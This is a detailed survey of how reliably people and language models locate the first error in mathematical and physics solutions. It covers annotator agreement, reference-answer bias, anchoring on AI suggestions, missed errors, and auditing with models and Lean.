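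The published labels are those left after the last review, so readers can't tell from them how often a reviewer overruled the first annotator, or whether the labels on some proofs changed more than once. The hardest material in any of the five collections therefore has no agreement figure to compare with the ProcessBench votes.

### Six annotators on physics solutions

In the pilot mentioned earlier, Yeadon and colleagues also measured agreement on several questions about the same solutions. They set aside nine physics questions for the pilot. The lead author annotated the nine model-written solutions to three of these questions as worked examples and recorded a training video. The six annotators then marked the 18 solutions to the other six questions. The results exclude two more people who started but did not finish.

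For each solution, the annotators recorded whether the final answer was correct, which step contained the first error, whether the reasoning was coherent, and what type of error occurred. Pairs of annotators agreed less as the questions became more specific.

| Question | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% |
| Where is the first error, within one step? | 64.3% |
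| Where is the first error, exactly? | 43.4% |

The 85.9% agreement on detection is close to the 87% that Uesato and colleagues found for solutions with correct answers, but it is a much better result after correcting for chance. In the physics project's final dataset, 107 of the 237 solutions contained an error. If the pilot solutions were similar, two people guessing at those rates would agree about half the time, and the chance-corrected score would be about 0.72, compared with 0.34 for the Uesato result. On the question about coherence, the annotators chose the same answer in 92.2% of 103 judgements, so they would have agreed most of the time even without reading carefully. Yeadon and colleagues dropped that question from the main study.

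Agreement within one step looks more meaningful for the annotators than for the eight language models described earlier. After correcting for chance on a ten-step solution, the annotators' score rises from about 0.37 for the exact step to 0.50 within one step. They often seem to have looked at the same part of the argument but disagreed about which of two neighbouring steps to mark. The calculation assumes that the pilot solutions have about ten steps, but the conclusion is the same for twelve.

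The sample has only 18 solutions to six questions, and solutions to the same question tend to be similarly difficult, so the true rates could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The questions are also about physics, where annotators can agree about all the mathematics but disagree about a physical assumption. For example, one question that the project later dropped required a value for the maximum number of load cycles in a metal fatigue formula. The reference answer assumes 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard.

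The main study can't provide a larger sample, because hardly any solution had two human readers. The annotators returned 204 complete annotations covering 198 solutions. The researchers compared these with labels from language models, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which labels came from people and which from models. The lead author's decisions set 42 of the 237 final labels, including 16 of the 24 in the small but important group of flawed solutions with correct answers.

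### Why some projects report higher agreement

Some recent projects report agreement above 90% on material at least as hard as MATH. Most of them measure agreement on something other than the position of the first error.

*StepMathAgent* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest agreement, 95%, from repeated cross-checks. Its six annotators, all with at least a master's degree, divided 1,000 model-written solutions into steps and labelled each step as correct, incorrect, or correct but meaningless because it builds on an earlier mistake. The paper does not specify whether the 95% is agreement on steps, whole solutions or the scores calculated from them.

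If the 95% figure measures agreement on individual steps, agreement on the first error could be much lower. To agree that the first error is at step 10, two annotators must give the same verdict on all ten steps. If they agree on each step 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a first error at step 5, the chance is about 77%.

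Annotators who label every step also agree more often by chance than annotators who each name one step, because most steps are correct. In *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), six annotators labeled every step of solutions to mathematics and science problems, and 21.6% of the steps were wrong. Two people who each marked a random 21.6% of those steps as wrong would agree on 66% of the steps, while two people who each picked one step out of ten at random would pick the same step 10% of the time.

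Annotators' instructions also affect how often they agree. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how language models handle familiar puzzles, three people labelled errors in the reasoning steps, with pairwise agreement of 90%, 93% and 89%. When uncertain, they were instructed to mark an error if the reasoning seemed questionable or insufficiently justified. This rule can raise agreement without helping annotators find more errors, because two who are uncertain will both mark the step as wrong. It probably also leads them to reject more sound steps.

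Annotators agree less on harder problems, even when the question is yes-or-no. In *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), graduate students in science and engineering solved each problem and then judged whether a model's answer was correct. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and works for any number of annotators, was 0.87 for problems derived from GSM8K and 0.76 for harder problems derived from MATH. Agreement fell most for computational errors, from 0.91 to 0.70, and barely changed for logical errors (0.80 and 0.78). A slip in a long algebraic calculation may be harder to tell apart from a faulty method than a slip in grade-school arithmetic.

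Liang and colleagues also excluded all work by any annotator whose accuracy against the consensus fell below 90%. They kept only answers with at most one typical error, and left out items with several independent errors that they could not reliably order. Two careful annotators might name different first errors in such items.

The next table puts the main figures side by side. An asterisk marks an estimate calculated from a project's published numbers.

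| Project | Material | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position of the first error** | | | |
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school problems | 92% | 0.92 |
| Daheim and colleagues | Grade-school problems | 81%* | 0.75 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Grade-school to olympiad problems, including discarded solutions | At most 64%* | – |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Hard physics questions | 43% | 0.37* |
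| **Whether there is an error** | | | |
| Liang and colleagues | Problems derived from GSM8K | 96%* | 0.87 |
| Liang and colleagues | Problems derived from MATH | 89%* | 0.76 |
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school solutions with correct answers | 87% | 0.34 |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Hard physics questions | 86% | 0.72* |
| **Errors in individual steps** | | | |
| *PHANTOM RECALL* | Logic puzzles | 91% | – |
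| **Unit not stated** | | | |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Mathematics from school to university level | 95% | – |

Raw agreement on whether a solution contains an error stays between 86% and 96%, whatever the material. Agreement on where the error is falls by half between the easiest problems and the hardest. The rows also differ in their labelling rules and annotators, so the fall can't be attributed to difficulty alone. ProcessBench provides the best check on the effect of difficulty because it used one protocol for all four of its subsets. Its annotators' unanimity on flawed solutions fell by about 19 percentage points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, even after the researchers had removed the solutions on which the experts disagreed most.

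## What annotators are shown besides the solution

Some of the annotators behind these agreement figures had only the problem and its correct answer, others had a full worked solution, and some could also consult a language model. This help can make the job easier, but it can also influence which step a person marks.

### Answers and worked solutions

OpenAI gave PRM800K labellers the final answer to each problem because it sometimes helps them resolve their own misunderstandings. It withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one route to the answer.

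The annotators who produced the 2022 GSM8K labels were given the dataset's worked solutions, and their work showed some of the bias that OpenAI wanted to avoid. They were initially asked to correct each wrong step, and some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model's earlier steps followed a different but valid approach. The same habit could affect labels. Suppose three tickets cost $18 each, with $2 off each one. The reference solution subtracts first and gets 3 × 16 = 48, while the model's solution starts with 3 × 18 = 54 and then subtracts 6. An annotator who looks for the 54 in the reference solution won't find it, and might mark a correct step as wrong.

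Pandit and colleagues gave the Hard2Verify annotators official competition solutions and warned them that other approaches might also be valid. The annotators could also use the internet, Python, Wolfram Mathematica and language models, but only as aids. Language models are a particular risk because the benchmark tests how well they find errors. If annotators relied on them for difficult steps, the answer key may be missing errors that models tend to overlook.

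The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and only had to find errors in existing solutions, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to approach a problem, which affected the speed and quality of their work. Zheng and colleagues then gave them reference solutions and answers, and told them to keep checking every step. The account of the problem is based on annotators' feedback, and the paper gives no figures for speed or accuracy before and after the change.

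PRM800K's labelling rule may partly explain why its labellers didn't need worked solutions. They could reject a step they couldn't check quickly, whereas a ProcessBench annotator still had to decide whether such a step was right.

References can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the supplied answers incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions in their final dataset. Annotators given a wrong reference might look for an error in a correct solution, or trust a flawed one that reaches the same wrong answer.

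### How a known answer changes the task

In the Durham physics dataset, every solution whose final answer differs from the reference answer contains an error, compared with 16% of those whose answer matches. Before reading the steps, an annotator who compares the answers therefore either knows there is an error or has good reason to expect none.

A mismatch doesn't show where the error is, and it may draw the annotator to a step near the end. In the 20! example from the first section, an annotator who works backwards from the wrong answer first reaches s₁₄, which is also false. If they stop there, they have found a real mistake, but their label is twelve steps too late.

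Annotators who see that a solution's final answer matches the reference answer may check its steps less carefully. This is fairly safe for grade-school problems, where few solutions with correct answers contain a wrong step, but not for the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, where about half do. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels may have this problem, because the people who settled them knew the reference answers and could have missed subtle errors in solutions with correct answers.

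### Testing the effect on language models

Yeadon and colleagues tested how seeing the reference answer affects eight language models' search for the first false step in a solution. Each model checked the 237 solutions with and without the reference answer. When the researchers supplied it, they told the model that the reference answer was correct and warned that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

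| Average over eight models | No answer | Trusted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of detection | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Flawed solutions flagged | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Sound solutions passed | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| First error located exactly | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| Marked a step after the first error | 0.209 | 0.347 |
| Marked a step before the first error | 0.147 | 0.110 |

Showing models the answer improved detection much more than localisation. When models flagged a flawed solution, they named the right step about 42% of the time without the answer and 45% with it (the fourth row divided by the second). Most of the gain in localisation therefore came from flagging more solutions. With the answer, the models also placed more of their marks too late, which would fit working backwards from a wrong result, though the experiment can't establish this.

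The improvement in finding flawed solutions came from those with wrong answers, where seeing the trusted answer raised the share that models flagged by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). This gives no evidence that the trusted answer helped with these solutions, but the sample is too small to establish that it hurt.

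Models of very different ability also detected wrong-answer solutions at similar rates when they were given a trusted answer. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528, little better than chance, while Fable 5 scored 0.844. Given the answer, they flagged 96.2% and 98.8% of the wrong-answer solutions, respectively. A qualifying test for human annotators could likewise fail to separate strong annotators from weak ones if it supplied the answers and scored only detection.

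The researchers then told seven of the models that false answers were correct. For 82 flawed solutions, the false answer was the solution's own wrong result. Models flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these solutions than with the true answer, and 38.9 points fewer than with no answer. In 177 cases, a model had correctly identified the first wrong step when given no answer. With the matching false answer, the models judged the solution correct in 98 of these cases (55%), compared with 2 when given the true answer.

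The model checked 50 sound solutions against a wrong reference answer, taken from another model's solution to the same question. It flagged 58 percentage points more of them than when it was given the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, it marked a step within the reasoning as wrong, although the reasoning had no labelled error. A label that points to a specific step can therefore result from a mismatch with the reference answer, so on its own it is weak evidence of careful reading.

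These results are about language models, and people may respond differently. An annotator who has worked out why a step is wrong may trust that reasoning over the reference answer, or report the problem as faulty. The GSM8K project provides only indirect evidence about people. Its annotators had reference solutions during training-data collection, but they often disagreed about whether solutions with correct final answers contained an error. Reduced vigilance could contribute to that disagreement, but so could errors that are harder to see.

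The same experiment would work with human annotators. Each would see some solutions alongside the true answer, some with no answer and a few with a false answer, assigned at random. The researchers would need to score detection and localisation separately, and include enough flawed solutions that reach the correct answer to measure any change in how carefully annotators check.

### Do worked solutions help with localisation?

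A worked solution lets the reader compare intermediate results as well as the final answer. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested how much this helps language models. They used the 1,002 flawed grade-school solutions that teachers had labelled for Daheim and colleagues, and another 2,077 from PRM800K.

Six models looked for the first error under three conditions: with no reference solution, with the dataset's reference solution, and with a corrected version of the flawed solution. To produce the corrected version, the model used the reference solution to repair the flawed one, keeping the flawed solution's method and changing only what was necessary. The table gives the percentage of first errors that each of four models located exactly.

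| Model | Grade-school: no solution | Reference | Corrected version | PRM800K: no solution | Reference | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do, but the differences between conditions are more informative. A reference solution usually helped, but even then the best model failed to locate more than a third of the grade-school errors. A corrected version of the flawed solution usually helped more, probably because it was easier to compare with the original. In one example, the flawed solution has six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference solution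 is more direct and has three. The two share no intermediate values until the fourth step of the flawed solution.

A model's correction can mislead. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the first error in place and added false steps further down that led to the reference answer. In a manual check of 90 corrections across the models, about 70% of this model's were accurate, compared with over 93% for most of the others. A corrected solution might help human annotators too, but someone would have to check it first.

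References can also help or mislead models that evaluate whole proofs. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a language-model agent for open mathematical problems, a model partly identified the weak point of a flawed proof but rated the proof as needing only minor revisions. Once given a human solution, the model identified a substantial missing component. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), by contrast, a model compared AI-written proofs with a more extensive human proof and flagged them for omitting the case of the cube. The statement didn't require that case, and two experts overruled the model.

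### Labelling afresh and confirming a proposed step

Annotators may also be shown a proposed label. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 named the first wrong sentence in model-written solutions to mathematical problems and logic puzzles. A human inspector read each proposed sentence and checked the preceding text for an earlier error. The inspector accepted 169 of 180 labels (93.9%), with 82 of 90 accepted in mathematics and 87 of 90 in logic.

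Checking a proposed label is easier than labelling from scratch. Someone who labels a ten-step solution chooses among eleven answers, including "none", while an inspector decides only whether one proposed answer is acceptable. The difference matters when two neighbouring steps are both defensible as the first error. Suppose this is true of 40% of solutions, and a person and a model each pick one of the two steps at random. They will disagree on half of those solutions, so their labels will match only 80% of the time even if neither makes a mistake. An inspector who accepts any defensible label would approve all of the model's labels.

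An acceptance rate also includes any mistakes that the inspector overlooks. Let a be the share of the model's labels that are correct and c the share of its mistakes that the inspector catches. If the inspector never rejects a correct label,

rejection rate = (1 − a) × c

The inspector in this study rejected 6.1% of the labels. If the inspector caught every mistake, the model was right 93.9% of the time. That falls to 87.8% if the inspector caught only half of the mistakes, and to 75.6% if only a quarter. Seeing a proposed label first could lead the inspector to catch fewer mistakes because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial suggestion.

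*ProofCouncil* reports a similar case involving language models. A critic that had followed the earlier drafts of one proof accepted incomplete versions at seven stages, while a critic that had not seen that history rejected all of them.

Yeadon and colleagues had physicists and models label independently, and the models reached their labels through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 challenged it, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also made a separate label, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing the whole exchange.

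The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of the solutions that both had labelled, and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. Corrected for chance, this agreement is 0.43, slightly above the estimate of 0.37 for pairs of people in the pilot.

The 51.4% may be based on a small number of solutions. Yeadon and colleagues mention 19 solutions for which the physicists' answer, the models' answer and the final label were all the same step. If those are all the matches, the figure is 19 out of 37, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%.

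The gap between 93.9% and 51.4% doesn't measure anchoring, because the physics questions were much harder and the people and models were different.

When settling disagreements, the lead author did not see the source of each label but did consult Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so AI suggestions may have influenced some of the final labels.

### When people follow AI suggestions

AI critiques can help people find errors they would otherwise miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), a model's critiques helped people find flaws in the model's own answers. But a critique may also flag a sound step as wrong or miss the real error, so how much it helps depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad. Several experiments have measured this ability on tasks other than finding mathematical errors.

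*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong. The second increase was not statistically significant.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people who saw a wrong AI label with no explanation made significantly more wrong decisions than people who saw no suggestions on the same questions. With the wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and participants recruited online 75.5% of the time. The tutors' expertise gave them only some protection.

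Showing people the reasons for a judgement doesn't necessarily make them more critical of it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that fact-checkers relied too much on a model's judgement when they also saw its evidence and reasoning, or its confidence. Search results alone, or a debate, caused less over-reliance but brought no improvement when the model was right, possibly because the fact-checkers ignored them.

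*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a better balance in the review of court cases. Reviewers caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, and its correct advice helped more than its wrong advice hurt. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement, so this result may not apply to mathematical steps on which a model does worse than the annotator.

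In *LeanSide* (2026), students looked for mistakes in their own proofs with feedback from a formal proof checker. One student rejected a message that ‖Q‖, the norm of a matrix, was "not a defined operation". The student searched online, saw an AI-generated overview that began "Yes, you can", and stopped reading. After a later message that a matrix can't equal a single number, the student went back to the overview, saw that it referred only to specific kinds of norm, and accepted that the first message had been right.

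The software in that study sometimes corrected a student's mistake while translating their work into formal language, and then verified the corrected version. This could have hidden the mistake, but in 11 attempts students found their error, such as a missing matrix transpose, by noticing that the verified statement differed from what they had written.

The models tested in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) at first endorsed incorrect proofs and defended them with plausible but unfounded arguments. They were more useful once a person had pointed out a possible flaw, because they could follow the suggested reasoning and do the algebra. An annotator might therefore do better to look for a possible flaw first and then ask a model to check it.

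Annotators can also be helped without being shown a proposed label. The interactive layouts that Zhou and colleagues tested helped students find errors without an AI critique, so students had no suspected error to accept or reject.

It is probably safest to have annotators record a label before they see an answer or suggestion, then let them revise it. When Yeadon and colleagues' models gave a verdict before they were shown the answer and then reconsidered, exact localisation reached 0.418, compared with 0.379 when they had the answer from the start. But on flawed solutions with correct answers, the models were 18.9 percentage points more likely to withdraw a correct flag after seeing the answer than after reconsidering without it. A project should therefore keep both labels and have someone else examine any that change.

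Researchers could measure anchoring directly by mixing in proposed labels they know to be wrong, much as OpenAI mixed quality-control problems into PRM800K. The share of these labels that annotators reject would estimate c. Giving other annotators the same solutions without a proposed label would show how many of the missed errors people find on their own.

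## Errors that annotators miss

Disagreement between annotators shows which solutions need another look. But when every annotator misses the same error, they all record "none", and their agreement gives no sign that the solution needs rechecking.

Suppose three people read the same 100 flawed solutions, and each misses the error in 30. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the error in only about 3 solutions (0.3³ = 2.7%), and they will disagree about whether about 63 others contain one. If they all miss the same 30, they will never disagree, but they will mark 30 flawed solutions as correct. The labels are much worse in the second case, even though each person is equally accurate in both.

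Agreement figures alone can't show where real annotators fall between these extremes. Finding errors that all the annotators missed takes other evidence, such as a wrong final answer or a check by a new expert, a language model or a formal proof checker.

### Solutions with wrong answers

The easiest way to catch a missed error is to check the final answer, since a wrong one normally means that at least one step is wrong. The ProcessBench experts found no error in a wrong-answer solution in under 1% of cases, and Zheng and colleagues discarded those solutions. They don't specify what total the 1% refers to. If it refers to all of the roughly 4,900 solutions that the experts read, and half of those had wrong answers, the experts missed the errors in at most about 2% of the wrong-answer solutions.

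This is a good result, but it covers only detection. If the first error is in s₂ and the experts mark s₆, they have missed an error that can't be found from the wrong answer. The figure also describes the group's vote, so individual experts may have missed more.

The experts may have been right to pass some of the discarded solutions, because the reference answers may have been wrong.

### Solutions with correct answers

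The experts marked an error in 521 of the 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers. Zheng and colleagues found that this rate rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and that no model was much worse than the rest.

These are rates of errors found. The number missed depends on the catch rate d, the share of flawed solutions that the experts' vote labels as flawed. If the experts marked a share p of the solutions, and never marked a sound one, the true share of flawed solutions is p/d. The share of flawed solutions among those they passed is then

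p(1 − d) / (d(1 − p))

The table shows the result for two assumed catch rates.

| Subset | Experts marked an error | Flawed among passed, if d = 90% | Flawed among passed, if d = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 11.9% | 35.8% |

If annotators caught errors at the same rate, they would miss very few in the grade-school solutions, but up to a third of the Omni-MATH solutions labelled "none" could contain an error.

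The experts missed very few errors in solutions with wrong final answers, but they may have missed a larger share in solutions with correct ones. They had the reference answers, so they knew to keep looking when the final answer was wrong but had no such cue when it was correct. Mistakes that leave the answer intact may also be harder to see. If all the experts overlook such a mistake, no rule removes the solution, so it goes into the benchmark as error-free.

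The true rates are harder to estimate because Zheng and colleagues discarded the 30% of solutions on which experts failed to agree. If most of those solutions contained subtle errors, the published rates are too low for typical model output. The rates would be too high if the disagreements came mainly from false alarms.

Yeadon and colleagues found a rate of 16% in physics solutions with correct answers, far below the Omni-MATH figure. But stronger models wrote those solutions, and the labelling rule was more lenient, so the difference isn't evidence that physics reasoning is sounder.

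In principle, the overlap between two annotators' marks can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Among correct-answer solutions from the weakest model version that Uesato and colleagues tested, each annotator marked an error in 19.8% on average, and both did in 7.9%. If every mark was right and the annotators worked independently, each caught about 40% of the errors (7.9 divided by 19.8). About half of these solutions would then be flawed, including 18% of the total in which both annotators missed the error.

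This estimate of missed errors is hard to believe for grade-school problems. It is probably too high because many marks made by only one annotator were false alarms. Errors that all the annotators miss lower the estimate, because they don't enter the calculation. The method would be more useful if an expert first confirmed each marked error.

PRM800K gives little evidence about missed errors in solutions with correct answers. Lightman and colleagues collected most of its labels in the second phase, and the vast majority of those were for solutions with wrong answers. They also graded the quality-control questions against their own reading of the solutions, so a labeller who found a real error that the researchers had overlooked would have failed that question.

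### Three errors that a correct answer can hide

An unstated condition in a routine step can be easy to miss. Suppose the problem is to find the whole number x for which (x + 1)² = 4x². A solution takes square roots to get x + 1 = 2x and concludes that x = 1. The answer is right, and substituting it into the equation gives 4 = 4. But taking square roots this way is valid only if x + 1 and 2x have the same sign. The equation also holds for x = −1/3, where x + 1 is 2/3 and 2x is −2/3. The step leaves out this value, and the final answer is right only because the problem asks for a whole number.

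*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) gives an example from a research paper in which a forgotten condition had more serious consequences. Two equations define a set, but the proof of one lemma used only one of them. According to the correction note, the mistake affects the main result, and it is now unknown whether that result is true.

Two wrong steps can also cancel out. This solution adds the first ten odd numbers:

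- s₀: The tenth odd number is 2·10 + 1 = 21.
- s₁: The average of the numbers is (21 − 1)/2 = 10.
- s₂: The sum is 10·10 = 100.

The tenth odd number is 19, so the first error is in s₀. The average of evenly spaced numbers is half the sum of the first and last, but s₁ uses half the difference, so its method is also wrong. The two errors cancel, so the average of 10 and the final answer are both correct. This happens for any number of terms n, because the solution always gives n², the correct sum. Testing the method on other values of n therefore wouldn't expose the errors.

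The third case is a misapplied theorem. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions they have not yet published. One problem is to determine whether a heat equation with random noise has at most one invariant measure, roughly a long-run statistical equilibrium. It does. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that reaches this conclusion by citing a theorem as though it held for every starting point. The theorem is guaranteed to hold only for almost every starting point, so it can fail on a set of probability zero.

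That difference is harmless in many arguments but crucial in this one, because a second equilibrium could exist entirely inside the excluded set. The editors thought a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

Recalculating each line would expose the mistakes about odd numbers, but the reader has to check what a step assumes to catch the square-root error or the misapplied theorem.

### Errors in expert-made material

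Reference answers contain mistakes too. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 defective answers among 99 physics questions, or about 16%. Given the sample size, the rate for similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 25%. The sample is weaker evidence about other kinds of question, because the researchers selected text-only questions that required several steps of physical reasoning.

The problems can also be faulty. Of the 90 questions intended for the main study, Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 during labelling. Some were ill-posed or inconsistent, and others had more than one defensible answer. Three were set in an alternative universe whose physical rules were too loosely specified to determine a unique answer. Yeadon and colleagues also corrected the answers to 14 other questions, so 25 of the 90 (28%) had a defect that could have misled an annotator. Easier questions can be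 faulty too. Uesato and colleagues removed some GSM8K problems because annotators had flagged them as ambiguous.

Barkallah and colleagues used a text search and a language model to find mathematics research papers, posted between 2023 and 2025, with revision notes about a corrected theorem, lemma or proposition. They then checked candidates by hand until they had 100 papers, which contained 109 known errors. In one case, a reader had pointed out a mistake in the calculations behind a lemma.

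The collection can't show how common errors are, because every paper in it was chosen for having one. It also omits errors that the authors never found or never mentioned. If a language model reports an additional error in one of these papers, it could be a false alarm or a real error, so Barkallah and colleagues treat their count of false alarms as an upper limit.

### Whether referees find the same errors

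First Proof's organisers released a first batch of problems in February 2026. They did not grade the entries formally, but checking them was still difficult. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, described a reader's likely reaction: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake". Expert vocabulary normally suggests that the writer understands the subject, so a reader may not expect a basic mistake.

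For the second batch, about 30 mathematicians refereed 39 solutions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per solution. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. Referees could ask each other clarifying mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgements, so their reports are only partly independent.

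The three referees agreed on the most blatant flaws. For example, one solution to a geometry problem quotes a theorem that is essentially the statement to be proved, and attributes it to an earlier paper that doesn't contain it. All three referees identified this flaw.

The editors' summaries show less overlap between referees on other solutions. Two referees recommended major revisions to the same proof about von Neumann algebras. One thought an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it, while the other identified a missing ingredient in a definition and unjustified computations. In another case, the referees agreed that a proof had a major gap but debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. In a proof about Möbius bands, one referee questioned a step that turned out to follow directly from a textbook formula.

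Referees can reach the same verdict without finding the same errors. The summaries don't list everything each referee noticed, so readers can't use them to calculate how often one referee missed an error that another found.

Barkallah and colleagues turned the full referee reports into a benchmark. They excluded one system's solutions, which had many errors each, and kept only the remaining solutions whose verdict the referees agreed on. That left three correct proofs and 13 flawed ones. GPT-5.5 merged the reports on each proof, listed the distinct errors and noted which referees had raised each one. The 13 flawed proofs have 24 errors in total.

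This selection leaves out proofs that one referee passed and another faulted, which are the best place to look for oversights. The researchers also treat the 24 errors as a complete list, which is doubtful because a referee who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to look for more. About 23% of the errors that their checking system reported in a single run matched nothing on the list. The researchers count these as false alarms, but some could be real errors that the referees missed or didn't write down.

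A proof that passes grading may still contain errors. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a submission in First Proof's third batch, from October 2026, counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on nine of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this threshold allows minor, easily corrected errors. An annotator looking for the first error might still mark a step in some of those nine proofs.

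### Language models as auditors

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model can find errors that earlier reviewers missed. One part of their system, OSVerify, searches for possible errors in the whole solution and in progressively smaller pieces of it. The other part decides whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

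Judging a specific proposed error is easier for a model than judging a whole solution. Nie and colleagues tested the same model on both tasks, using research-level proofs. They measured how well its scores separated flawed cases from sound ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on specific proposed errors. If people also find proposed errors easier to judge, an expert auditor could review more solutions by checking the errors a model proposes.

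The researchers used OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in an area of mathematics. It found at least one nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revisions. OSVerify also found a mistake in an early version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed that mistake.

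These findings show that repeated review, by people or by models, can miss a real error. They don't give an error rate for annotated solutions, which are much shorter than research papers.

Repeating the same review is particularly ineffective when reviewers miss the same errors. For *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find the first error in each of 200 solutions to arithmetic and logic puzzles. A single answer was right 51.6% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 241 answers was right 51.0% of the time. On 90 of the solutions, the model gave the same label all 241 times. Human annotators vary more than repeated runs of one model, but more votes won't help them either if they all miss the same errors.

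An AI audit also misses errors. Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on Hard2Verify, using a fairly weak model and allowing at most 5% of the sound solutions to be rejected. OSVerify rejected 84.7% of the flawed solutions, compared with 69.2% when the same model judged each whole solution repeatedly and the verdict was decided by vote. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring. They also treated the human labels as correct, so any error that OSVerify found and the annotators missed would count against it.

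The published checks on PRM800K and ProcessBench compare annotators with each other or with the researchers, so they don't measure how many final labels an independent panel would overturn. ProcessBench would be a good dataset to audit first. It has 1,179 solutions labelled "none" (no wrong step), all with correct final answers, and only 241 of them are from Omni-MATH. A model could propose errors in those 241, and experts who hadn't seen the original labels could confirm or reject each one.

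The researchers could measure how many errors the audit misses by mixing in solutions that reach the correct answer but contain known errors. If the audit caught 80% of the known errors and found 20 errors in the original solutions, the best estimate of the total in the original solutions would be 25. That estimate would be too low if the known errors were easier to find than the unknown ones.

### Formal proof checkers

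Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check completely. It accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, so persuasive wording makes no difference. To confirm an error in an ordinary solution with Lean, someone has to translate the disputed claim into the language and prove that it is false.

Wang and colleagues built FaithSieve to do this automatically. It splits each step into smaller inferences, selects the suspicious ones, restates each as a separate claim, and translates it into Lean. The system then tries to prove the claims that look right and disprove those that look wrong. If an attempt times out after ten minutes, the result is inconclusive, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that a claim is false.

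In one example, the problem is to find the smallest number of squares of polynomials with rational coefficients that add up to X² + 7. A solution claims that four are enough, using the polynomials X² + 2, −1, −1 and −1. For X = 0, the squares are 4, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 7. A reader who tests only X = 0 would accept the claim. But for X = 1, the squares add up to 12 instead of 8, and in general the sum is X⁴ + 4X² + 7. Lean verified a proof that these polynomials don't work.

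A proof can establish whether a claim is false, but showing that the claim is the first error also requires checking the steps before it.

The translation may change the argument when it splits a step into smaller inferences. Two experts reviewed 50 solutions that the system had split up and concluded that 43 preserved the original first error. Lean may also prove a result without checking each inference the solution used to reach it. If a solution argues from a to b and then from b to c, a proof that a implies c doesn't show that either inference is valid.

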